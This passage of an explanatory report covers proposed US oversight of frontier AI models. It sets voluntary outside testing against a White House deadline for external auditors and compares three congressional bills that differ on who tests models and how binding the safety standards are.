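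Several of the outside tests described earlier depend on the companies' consent. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups objected that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow, and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body, the SI Force, has since given developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose their own auditors, they could still favour lenient ones.

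Three bills before Congress in early December would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. According to Hashim and colleagues, they differ mainly in who does the testing and how strict the standards are:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards.
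- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, with independent organisations doing the checks.
- The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, by which time several new generations of models may be in use. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, includes a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This would not solve the problem of volunteers.

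If one of the three stronger bills passed, developers of the most advanced models could no longer choose whether to take part. There are so few of these models that the regulator could have all of them tested rather than a sample. But the bills don't cover the thousands of ordinary products that companies build with AI. An agency would need authority from another law to inspect a random sample of customer-service chatbots or recruitment tools.
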